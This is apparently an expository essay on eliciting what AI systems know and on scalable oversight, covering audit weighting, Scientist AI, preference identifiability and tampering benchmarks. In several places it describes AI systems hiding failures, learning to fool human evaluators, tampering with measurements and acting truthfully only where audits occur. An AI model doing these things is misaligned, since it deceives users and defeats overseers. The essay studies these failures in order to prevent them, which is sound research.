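With q = 5% and w = 1, the report is 0.96. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the 20% chance by calculating (0.96 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.2. But dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the report by 20, so a report of 0.97 would look like a 40% chance.

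Audits can also be wrong. If the auditor errs 10% of the time, independently of everything else, the required weight in the main example rises from 23.75 to about 29.7. But if the same fake fools both the auditor and the human, the audit is only another human estimate, and no weight will help.

The assumption that the AI can't tell which answers the developer will audit is harder to meet. The AI's incentive depends on the chance of an audit on the question it is answering. Suppose a developer audits 5% of answers overall but only 0.5% of the difficult ones, because they are expensive to check. If the AI can recognize a difficult case, the weight for those cases must exceed about 249. If the developer never audits them, the AI can be truthful wherever audits occur and copy the human everywhere else. This is a practical worry, since Bengio and colleagues cite recent evidence that AI systems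 can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour in response.

Wen and colleagues succeeded by rewarding true correctness, which offers some support for scoring against the truth. But they essentially audited every answer, so their experiment doesn't test whether a few heavily weighted audits would have the same effect. Training on rare, large rewards also tends to be noisy.

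### Correcting for what the person saw

A developer might adjust the ratings to account for the evidence that raters lacked, instead of gathering better evidence. In the installation example, ordinary RLHF favours whatever looks best in the log (J_obs). Lang and colleagues ask what a developer could learn from the same ratings if the developer knew what the user believed on seeing each log.

The user values a blank log at −1.2 and thinks it 20% likely to hide a failure. Let a be the value of doing nothing and b the value of a hidden failure. The developer then knows that

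0.8a + 0.2b = −1.2.

One equation can't determine two unknowns, but another kind of log might provide a second. Suppose the log also shows how long the assistant ran. The user thinks a blank log after a long run is 70% likely to hide a failure, and so values it at −4.2. If the length of the run doesn't otherwise matter to the user, then

0.3a + 0.7b = −4.2.

The only solution is a = 0 and b = −6, which are the true values. A visible failure is worth −5, so an assistant trained on the corrected values has no reason to hide its errors. (Comparisons reveal values only up to a constant. The example assumes that the visible outcomes settle it, and in any case a constant doesn't affect which policy is best.)

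The general result uses the same algebra. Let G be the true return and let B be a table of the person's beliefs, with a row for each thing they might observe and a column for each thing that might have happened. Even unlimited comparisons reveal only BG, the value the person expects given each observation. Another return function G̃ fits these comparisons equally well if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

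where c is a constant and BG′ = 0. In other words, G′ is a change that averages out to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever they observe. It must also be a possible return, which means a sum of rewards for the separate states that an attempt passes through. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*. When it contains only zero, the feedback determines which policy is best.

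The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because the only change that would leave the ratings the same can't be written as a sum of rewards for separate states. The installation example, as Lang and colleagues set it up, is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same confirmation whether or not the assistant chose to discard error messages. The ratings therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success.

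Suppose the user thinks success with errors discarded and success with errors shown are equally likely. The average of their values is 6, which fits the true values of 6 and 6, but also 10 for errors discarded and 2 for errors shown. If installation succeeds half the time, a learner that settled on the wrong pair would value discarding errors at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, and showing them at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5. It would train the assistant to hide its failures even though it had a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

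Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations in which the learner knew the simulated person's beliefs exactly. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three simulations. They attributed one of those three successes to luck because, according to the theory, some ambiguity remained. They also constructed a case in which a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than uncorrected training would.

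Developers can't look up a real person's beliefs, so they have to assume them. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The size of the errors in the values depends on how much the person's beliefs differ between observations. Suppose the user thinks that a blank log after a long run is 22% likely to hide a failure, barely more than the usual 20%, and the developer assumes 25%. Solving the two equations now gives b = −3.12 instead of −6. The developer's error of three percentage points undoes the correction, because hiding a failure now seems better than showing it.

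Developers can't infer the missing beliefs from the ratings alone. A rating of −1.2 could come from a user who sees a 20% chance of a loss of 6, or from one who sees a 10% chance of a loss of 12. In a complicated environment, people also don't have beliefs about every detail of what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about, or training a model to predict their beliefs. Developers could at least check such a model by asking people what they think happened, which is far easier than finding out what actually happened.

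Even a perfect correction recovers only what the person values. It doesn't show whether a failure went unrecorded in a particular blank log, so it helps only if the AI already knows whether one did and acts on that knowledge.

### Telling the AI who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving bad feedback uncorrected and adding to each training prompt a description of the evaluator whose feedback the example reflects. When people use the system, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead.

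The impossibility theorems suggest that a capable AI trained on a flawed evaluator's verdicts may learn to predict those verdicts. Evaluation-conditioned training tries to use this. If the AI has learned how its answers should vary with the evaluator, the developer can describe an evaluator who is never fooled and ask for the answers that would satisfy them. The hope is that the AI has already learned more than its training feedback rewarded it for saying, and that the new description will lead it to report this.

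Harris and colleagues first tested the idea on political bias. They generated articles from two progressive and two conservative viewpoints and trained versions of a small language model on them. In one version, every prompt carried a label naming the viewpoint. They then tested all versions on new questions, giving the labelled one a label it had never seen, "unbiased". A judge model rated 64.8% of its paired responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with randomly shuffled labels. So the meaning of the labels mattered, not just the extra text.

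Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%. Labels therefore reversed a little under half of the drop caused by the biased articles, and a developer who could avoid training on those articles would have done better. The judge came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect. Even-handedness is also a poor test of accuracy about hidden variables, since it measures whether a model treats two sides alike.

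Their other experiment uses one-digit addition problems, which have right answers. A user gives an answer, and the model must say whether it is correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earns 1 point. Approving it earns s points, where s, the evaluator's "suggestibility", varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. The average of s is 1, so a model that can't see s earns as much on average by approving a wrong answer as by rejecting it. One version of the model could see s, as a percentage in the prompt. When that version was in use, the developers set the percentage to 0%, lower than any value in training.

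| Training | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Shuffled labels | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct labels | 73.8% | 21.6% |

Half of the users' answers were wrong. Without labels, the two percentages add up to almost 100%, so the false-positive rate appears to be a share of all questions. If so, this model approved nearly every wrong answer. A model of this size can surely add two digits, so the gain probably came from giving answers it could already work out. But the gain was unreliable. Of the nine training runs with correct labels, six produced models that responded strongly to the label, and three produced models that remained sycophantic.

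The reward design also made this test easier than it looks. Whenever s was below 1, which was half of the range, the model earned more for rejecting a wrong answer than for approving it. Many evaluators in training therefore rewarded the truth, and setting the label to 0% only required the model to continue in the same direction. In the SmartVault, a good enough fake might fool every evaluator in training. The experiment doesn't show what a model would do if no evaluator had ever rewarded the right answer in such a case.

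Harris and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a model might take the label as a clue to which real evaluator is scoring it and ignore a description that fits no real evaluator. If told that its evaluator can't be fooled, it might answer as if the evaluator were the most careful human it encountered in training. They expect a model to take the description at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain. They also accept that a label can misdescribe the evaluator, but think it is easier to describe how feedback went wrong than to give perfect feedback. That seems right for known biases, such as a preference for agreement, though describing errors helps less when nobody has noticed them.

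### Separating facts from claims

To imagine an evaluator who is never fooled, an AI must be able to represent the truth separately from what anyone says about it. The "Scientist AI" design is meant to include this separation from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. Its central component, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), a probability that y is true.

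*Epistemic contextualization* first marks every record in the Predictor's training data as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, stored with its source and date. For example, a Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². It is true that the FAQ stated this, but the Predictor has to infer whether the claim itself is true.

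On its own, this would produce a system that is good at predicting what people say. The design therefore includes an Explainer, a model that proposes hidden statements that might explain a record. When the record is a claim that x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals. The Predictor must assign that statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain the data.

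Suppose the other evidence gives a 20% chance that the diamond is in the vault, and a guard is about to report on it. The guard reports "it's there" 95% of the time when it is. If the guard also says so 5% of the time when it is gone, the report raises the probability to

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83%.

Now suppose the plan produces footage so convincing that the guard would say the diamond is there 90% of the time even if it were gone. The guard's statement then raises the probability that the diamond is there only from 20% to 21%. The Predictor should give a 91% probability to "the guard will say the diamond is there" and a 20% probability to "the diamond is there". A user who wants to know whether the diamond is there needs the second probability.

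The calculation depends on knowing that the footage fools the guard 90% of the time. As with the raters misled by a shared cue, claims alone may not be enough to establish this. Bengio and colleagues rely on the rest of the data to settle such cases. Measurements limit what can be true, and one fact can explain claims made in many places and languages, so it should account for the data more compactly than a separate explanation for each claim. That argument is strongest in fields with many measurements. Where nearly all the evidence is testimony and nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the mistaken claim may be the best explanation available.

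### Training without a stake in the outcome

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a starting distribution P₀ with the dataset Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The Predictor's training loss is zero only when Q equals the posterior Pₙ for every question. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest when it approximates this posterior without any strategy of its own.

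They also require *consequence invariance*, which means that training must not reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. A developer may train it to predict the effects of announcing a forecast, but may not prefer one version because its forecasts lead to better results. Developers can add results they later observe to the data for a new training run. Hindsight ratings in the simulated shop break this rule because they reward an assistant for what happens after the customer takes its advice. Scoring a forecast after the event can cause a similar problem, since a system rewarded for predicting a price correctly can gain by making predictions that move the price.

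The formal definition considers ways of swapping possible futures that leave the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. Call one such swap σ. A consequence-invariant Predictor treats the swapped question like the original:

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

Training is consequence-invariant if swapping the futures leaves the probabilities of its updates unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is invariant.

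In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, with a probability that depends on the published forecast. Any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true, so a forecaster could steer the number. To bring it to +5 and keep it there, the forecaster would have to push it up from both −3 and +3. But the setup is the same in both directions, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes up at +3 must push down equally hard at −3 and can't steer towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards zero, because that treats both directions alike. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has.

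### What the safety theorem proves

Even with these rules, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues assume that a guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that seems too likely to contribute to a specified harm. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

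Sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

Pr(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. In each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. But the theorem doesn't give values for C or R, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The case for safety therefore depends on their informal arguments that both are small.

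They argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to wrongly approve 100 harmful turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

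A human simulator would violate the independence assumption. If the Predictor came to treat "this reply is harmful" as meaning "people would judge this reply harmful", it would wrongly answer "safe" whenever the harm is hard for people to see, and the 10,000 mistakes would share a single cause. Training could produce this misreading without any signal from the consequences, since predicting what people say is a large part of the task. Bengio and colleagues expect the misreading to fit the data less well, but that is an assumption about how the Predictor will understand language, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

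The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, because the theorem measures harm by Pₙ. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor that overlooks it can still count as safe. The argument also assumes that the guarded posterior would itself be safe, that nobody has chosen the data to steer the system, and that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which it may not be when a doctor needs an urgent diagnosis. There is no experimental evidence so far. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization has to achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it, and its results on accuracy assume that training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask.

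### What a confident answer is worth

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) conceded that the design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The system may answer "unknown" even when it has latent knowledge that a statement is true. He claims that people can trust it when it confidently answers "true" or "false", at least as data and computing power increase. In the later paper, a failure is an answer that is much more confident than the posterior, such as giving a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. Such answers should become vanishingly rare with enough training.

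Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. The claim "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is either true or false, even when it is uncertain whether the plan will cause harm. If the system can't confidently confirm that claim, people don't carry out the plan. This may be enough for safety, since an AI that doesn't report a theft it has noticed does less damage than one that falsely reports that the diamond is safe. However, the AI's silence wouldn't help people who want to know where the diamond is.

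Bengio and colleagues likewise write that the elicitation problem is "not fully resolved". The Explainer can propose only hidden statements that it can put into words, so the network may contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. Extracting that knowledge would require other methods, such as reading estimates from the network's internal activations.

When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the hidden variables drifts. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but said he couldn't completely rule it out. Drift matters more than withheld knowledge because it would undermine the assurance that the system's confident answers are trustworthy. If "the diamond is in the vault" came to mean "people would conclude that the diamond is in the vault", the system would confidently give false answers in cases where people would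 be misled.

He suggests testing whether statements have the same meaning in the system as in an ordinary language model. The paper adds tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and comparisons between "x is true" and "someone said x". These could catch many kinds of drift. But a system that substitutes what people would conclude for the truth could still pass the paraphrase and translation tests, because people usually draw the same conclusion from a sentence and its translation. To detect this error, a test would have to include cases where people are wrong and the tester knows it.

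## Whether every hidden variable has a true value

To catch drift, a tester needs a true value to compare the AI's answers with. A question about a diamond in a vault has one, since someone could open the vault and test the stone. But people also want AI systems to estimate what a customer wants or whether a patient is depressed. It is less obvious that those questions have a single right answer, or that any amount of data would reveal it.

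### Good predictions from a wrong model

Developers train most models to predict things they can observe, but a model that predicts well may still estimate its hidden variables poorly. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains when those estimates can be trusted. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. Training for predictive accuracy will then find that setting, given enough data and some technical conditions. If no setting reproduces the distribution, the model is mis-specified, and a parameter may have no true value.

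His example is a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. For instance, the true relationship might be y = x², with the line fitted by least squares to evenly spread values of x.

| Range of the data | Best line | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | y = −x − 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 to 3 | y = 5x − 6.17 | 0.17 |

Each line predicts fairly well in its own range, and more data from that range wouldn't change the line. But the slope is −1, 1 or 5 depending on where the developer collected the data. None of these is the true slope, because the relationship isn't a line.

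Perhaps nobody should expect a slope to have a true value, but the hidden variable in Steinhardt's other example is how much a shopper wants each drink, which seems to exist whether or not anyone models it. Suppose a shopper wants cold drinks on warm days and hot drinks on cold days, and half the days are warm. A model without weather data may estimate that the shopper likes both equally, because the shopper chooses each half the time. Its forecast of 50% for each drink is right on average, although the shopper is never indifferent. If the data include something correlated with warm weather, such as buying sunglasses, the model may attribute the taste for cold drinks to that instead. A variable labeled "utility" in the model therefore may not match the shopper's actual utility.

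Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what people do and infers what they want. If the AI is wrong about anything else that affects behaviour, that mistake can distort what it infers. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an AI that assumes people know everything will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink.

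People also put off things they care about. Suppose Alice counts unpleasantness or reward at half its size if it is a day away, and at a third if it is two days away. A tedious task has an unpleasantness of 1 on the day she does it and a reward of 2.5 the day after. Working today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25 to her, but working tomorrow seems worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33, so she waits. She reasons the same way every day until the deadline, when she works because her only alternative is not to do the task at all.

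Steinhardt and Evans simulated an Alice who had nine days to do such a task and did it on the last day. After six days, a system that assumed she was rational apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her caring little about the task. When she did it, the system treated her whole record as noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A system that allowed for this kind of discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that an AI that mistakes irrationalities for values may optimize for them.

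Choosing the system that predicts best may not correct the mistake. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, while a system that accounts for the goal but gets two days wrong scores only 98%. Steinhardt and Evans say it is reasonable to expect that accounting for the goal should improve many finer predictions, such as how the person goes about the task. But they point out that simpler models that relied mostly on the preceding words outperformed linguists' tree-structured models of sentences.

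Statisticians call a hidden variable identifiable if different values of it always lead to different predictions about the data. The accuracy of the raters who shared a misleading cue had a true value, but it was not identifiable from their ratings. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay objects that a capable AI would not keep fitting lines to a curve, but would try other kinds of model until one fitted. This would correct a model that fits the data badly, but it would not help choose between different models that all fit perfectly.

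### An experiment with known hidden states

Neuroscientists infer the hidden state of a brain circuit from the neurons they can record. They can't check the state itself, so they usually grade a model on how well it predicts the activity of neurons left out of its input. Dabholkar and Barak (2024) tested this practice in *When predict can also explain*, using simulated neurons whose hidden states they knew.

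The data came from a source that Dabholkar and Barak call the teacher, which moved through four states in a cycle with occasional random jumps. Each state set every neuron's probability of firing. They trained 400 student models, with 4 to 15 states each, and all predicted the left-out neurons well. They then used regression to try to reconstruct the teacher's states from each student's states, and vice versa.

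Reconstructing the teacher's states worked about equally well for every student, but reconstructing the students' states often failed because many students had added states that matched nothing in the teacher. One student with eight states had learned the correct cycle, plus a false branch leading into it and detours out of it. The false states did not hurt its predictions because they gave the neurons the same firing probabilities as the true ones.

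Mis-specification can't explain the false states, since every student had enough states to copy the teacher exactly. The result is partly good news for anyone who wants to build a reporter, because in this simple setting a model that predicted well did contain the true states. But Dabholkar and Barak had to know the true states already to find them in the model. Someone who had only the eight-state student would have no reason to think that half of its picture was wrong.

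Their remedy is to freeze the student and have it learn to predict new neurons from very few trials. A student with surplus states has to spread the same few trials over more states. In a small worked example, a student that uses separate states for two moments between which nothing has changed loses about 1/k in expected score, where k is the number of trials, while a student that uses one state for both loses 1/(2k). Among the simulated students that predicted best, those with the fewest false dynamics tended to do best on a six-trial version of the test. A penalty on unnecessary complexity can therefore help find the true states, but it doesn't help determine what someone wants.

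### Why did the chess player lose?

A chess player leaves her queen undefended and loses the game. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that her play fits very different explanations equally well. Most people would say that she wanted to win and missed the threat, but that is only one of those explanations.

Let π be her policy, meaning the move she would make in every possible position. Let R be her goal, a score for each move in each position, and let p be her planner, the process that turns a goal into moves. An explanation is a pair (p, R), and it fits if

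p(R) = π.

For any policy and any goal at all, some planner makes this true. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs to the chess player.

| Explanation | Her goal | How she chooses a move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To win | Plans badly |
| Ordinary, with both parts reversed | To lose | Pursues the opposite of her goal, and plans that badly |
| Rational | To make exactly the moves she makes | Takes the move that her goal scores highest |
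| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly those moves | Takes the move that her goal scores lowest |
| No goal | None | Makes the same moves whatever the goal |

In the rational case, R gives 1 point to the move she makes and 0 to all others, so choosing the highest-scoring move produces her moves. In the anti-rational case, R gives her move −1 and the others 0, so choosing the lowest-scoring move produces the same moves.

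Watching more games won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every position. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that data can never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. Asking her doesn't help either, because if the policy covers everything she does, saying "I was trying to win" is another action, and every explanation can be extended to fit it.

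Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for her moves is 10,000 bits long, and turning it into the explanation "she wants to make exactly these moves" takes another 50, for a total of 10,050. Every other explanation also determines her moves, once its planner is applied to its goal. If that step takes 50 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 9,950 bits, because it would then give a program for her moves shorter than 10,000. The rational, anti-rational and goalless explanations are therefore all close to the shortest possible. Reversing both parts of the ordinary explanation takes only a short instruction, so the reversed explanation is at most slightly longer than the ordinary one.

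They also argue, but don't prove, that the ordinary explanation is considerably longer than the others. It has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and in what circumstances, and people disagree about which choices count as biased. This step is less secure, because if the shortest program for her moves worked by representing a goal and planning badly towards it, the ordinary explanation would be about as short as the others. Even then, it would only tie with them, and any small difference in length would depend on the programming language chosen for the descriptions.

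The practical risk is large. Whatever an AI does for the player, her behaviour is consistent with some goal under which the AI falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's wants or rationality that don't come from observing their behaviour. People must share such assumptions, since they mostly agree about each other's goals. Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement needed a similar assumption, that raters do better than chance. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the reversed chess player, but not the one who wants exactly the moves she makes.

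A person's goals and preferences may not have true values. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) argues that having certain preferences is not a fact about the world but an interpretation that we choose to adopt. He writes that an AI that could predict human behaviour perfectly, but concluded that people are fully rational, "would not be wrong". A commenter on the essay compares preferences to temperature. Scales can assign any number to a given temperature, and a scale could even run backwards, but some things are still hotter than others. Likewise, the commenter argues, he prefers a happy life to one of agony, and anyone who denied this would be factually wrong.

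The commenter seems to be right that a fact can exist even if there are many possible ways to describe it. The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity can't determine a goal, but a goal may still exist. The temperature example works, though, because physicists can establish which of two objects is hotter without agreeing on a scale. Someone would have to find a comparable test for preferences.

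### When a concept matches nothing

An AI could know everything about the world and still be unable to tell whether a person's wishes had come true. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is because people care mostly about hidden variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. People also care about the true values of these variables. For example, someone who wants strangers to be happy wants more than to believe that they are.

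Suppose a person wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, neither "they are happy" nor "they are unhappy" is an accurate estimate, because the ghosts' happiness is a variable only in that person's model. The concept of a tree, by contrast, refers to a pattern that helps with prediction. You can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different way of thinking could discover the pattern. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the variables in a person's model, if any do.

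Wentworth considers this worse than the problem Steinhardt described. Developers can improve the AI's model, but they can't choose the human's. If the AI adopts the human's model, it will make the human's mistakes. If it uses a better model, some of the things people care about may have no counterpart in it. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour wouldn't fully show what they value, since their choices give no evidence of how much they value the happiness of people those choices can't affect.

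A mismatch can also be partial. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong contrasts a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car, with a change in the whole way of describing the world, where it may be unclear how to extend a concept. The SmartVault could produce a case between these two. If a plan cuts the diamond in two and leaves both halves on the pedestal, an AI that tracks every atom would represent exactly what happened, but "Is the diamond still there?" may have no definite answer. Friedl and colleagues' theorems avoid such cases by assuming that people and the AI use the same variables.

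A question can have a clear answer in some cases even if it doesn't in others. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* observes that we can know that someone is bald without a definition of baldness that settles every case. The vault's owner can also replace the vague question with ones that have true values even when the original doesn't, such as how many carats are on the pedestal or what a jeweller would pay for them.

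### Making false answers true by changing what they mean

A reporter's answer is true or false only given what its words refer to in the predictor, which developers don't specify. Training searches for a way to connect "diamond" and "in the vault" to the predictor's internal state that reproduces the labels, and there may be many. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, so this is a very weak requirement. The answers need to be true under the interpretation that people intend.

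More training data rules out interpretations that fit the labels by chance. Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no features that are unrelated to the diamond and vary like coin tosses. About one will match 20 training labels by luck, but almost certainly none will match 100. A rule that combines enough features to tell every training case apart can reproduce any set of labels, but developers can penalize complicated rules.

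Neither remedy rules out interpreting "diamond" as whatever looks like a diamond on camera. The predictor has to represent how things will look in order to predict the footage. If people have labelled even a few good fakes as diamonds, this interpretation fits the labels better than the intended one. The reporter would then read its answers directly from the predictor's state, as a direct translator does. Every answer would be true under this interpretation, but the reporter would give people the same false assurances as a human simulator.

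### What can give a variable a true value

Steinhardt proposes testing a hidden variable by its predictions across many situations, including ones that would arise only if someone intervened. The line fitted between 0 and 1 fails this test, since it predicts about 2.83 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. Before the walker sets out, a friend could tell them that the café is closed and see whether they go anyway. Someone who didn't care about Alice's task would refuse to make a binding promise to do it tomorrow, while Alice would have no reason to refuse. Interventions can also separate "the diamond is there" from "it looks as if the diamond is there", because covering the camera changes how things look without moving the diamond.

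This gives a true value to variables that have effects of their own, including physical facts, what people know, and the parts of what they want that would show in some choice. It doesn't give one to the chess player's goal, because the rival explanations make the same predictions for every position an experimenter could set up. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model on situations that never occur.

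An experimenter might do better by examining the player's internal workings. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that her opponent's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* explains that her behaviour constrains the combination of her beliefs and preferences but neither one alone. If a program made her decisions, its code could show whether it estimated his hand from the cards or from his manner. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and checking that also requires interpretation.

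Learning may provide another clue. The discussion of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a toddler who must repeatedly choose between a cupcake and a cricket. If the child eats the cricket at first but reliably chooses the cupcake by the fiftieth time, we naturally infer that the child prefers the cupcake. Similarly, if the chess player takes lessons and starts to win, she probably wanted to win all along. Both inferences rest on the modest normative assumption that practice brings people closer to what they want.

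Another reply is to require several independent measurements to agree. Dabholkar and Barak applied this to recordings from monkeys solving a maze task, where nobody knew the true hidden states. They trained many models and tried to reconstruct each one's states from every other's. Every model that predicts well should contain the true states, but false states should tend to differ between models, so a model whose states can be reconstructed from all the others probably has few false ones. In the simulation, where they could check, this method tracked the truth even better than the test with few trials.

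Convergence between very different methods is good evidence that a pattern is real, as with trees or temperature. Mercury and electrical thermometers work on different principles, and their agreement would be hard to explain if there were no temperature to measure. Convergence may also support a concept like depression, if questionnaires, behaviour and response to treatment all identify the same patients. Convergence is not good evidence when the measurements share a source of error. For example, many people in many countries have reported ghosts. Similarly, a hundred reporters trained on labels that count good fakes as diamonds could all learn the same wrong meaning.

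The safest course is to claim accuracy only for variables that have a reference measurement. These include the diamond, the weather at a station that someone could visit, and a bug that a later failure exposes, but not the chess player's goal or the happiness of ghosts. Feelings are a borderline case, because a self-report could serve as a reference measurement but has errors of its own. The measurement needn't be available in every case, as long as someone can make it in a representative sample that includes misleading cases.

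Restricting the claim also changes how testers should ask questions. If an AI can only answer "yes" or "no", it can't get credit for recognizing that a question has no true answer, and scoring it against human labels will reward it for inventing one. Testers could deliberately include questions like this, such as whether the diamond is still there after someone has cut it in two, and give credit for explaining why neither answer is right.

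## Tests in which the experimenter knows the answer and the overseer does not

Measuring the accuracy of an AI's estimates requires knowing the true values, but people most need the estimates when they don't know them. Researchers get around this by choosing a variable whose true value they know, withholding that value from the overseer, and testing whether some method of questioning the AI recovers it. People still disagree about how well success in such a test predicts success on questions that nobody can answer.

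### Designing the test

Experimenters first fix the question and the reference measurement. For the vault, the question might be whether the original diamond is in the room at noon, so someone would have to test the stone at that time. Nobody may use the results to train the AI, tune the method or pick the best of several versions. Some of the plans in the test must fool the overseer, and the experimenters must record the overseer's answers to know which cases were misleading. They then score the misleading cases separately and compare the method with one that copies the overseer's answers.

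Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, of which 4% are misleading.

| | Right in ordinary cases (960) | Right in misleading cases (40) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 960 | 0 | 96.0% |
| Estimator | 931 | 28 | 95.9% |
| Contrarian | 0 | 40 | 4.0% |

The copier scores 96% overall, although it is wrong every time the overseer is. The estimator scores slightly lower overall, although it is right in 97% of ordinary cases and 70% of misleading ones. A test has to report both the overall score and the score on misleading cases, because the second isn't enough by itself either: a contrarian that always contradicts the overseer gets all 40 misleading cases right.

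Forty cases is also a small sample. If the estimator gets 28 of them right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±14 points. The estimator is probably better than a coin toss, but its real accuracy could be 60% or 80%. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 323 misleading cases, or more than 8,000 cases in total if the experimenters draw cases at random. It takes less work to produce misleading cases on purpose and then weight the two scores by how common each type of case is in practice.

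But cases produced on purpose tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 40 cases are five examples each of eight kinds of tampering, and the estimator gets either all five examples of a kind right or all five wrong. The test then has only eight independent results, and the interval is roughly ±32 points.

### Tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues turned the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program begins with a list, the vault, that contains a Diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" then take actions that may change the vault. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". The true value is whether a Diamond object is still in the list.

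In one program, the protector inserts a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and description. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

The programs were built from 29 easy templates for actions, which never produce fake positives, and 76 hard ones. The training data contained 5,000 programs built only from easy templates and 20,000 that could include hard ones. A detection method could use the measurements from all 25,000 programs, but the true values only from the 5,000 easy ones, where the two always match. Fake positives made up 10% of the harder training programs and 40% of the programs in the final test.

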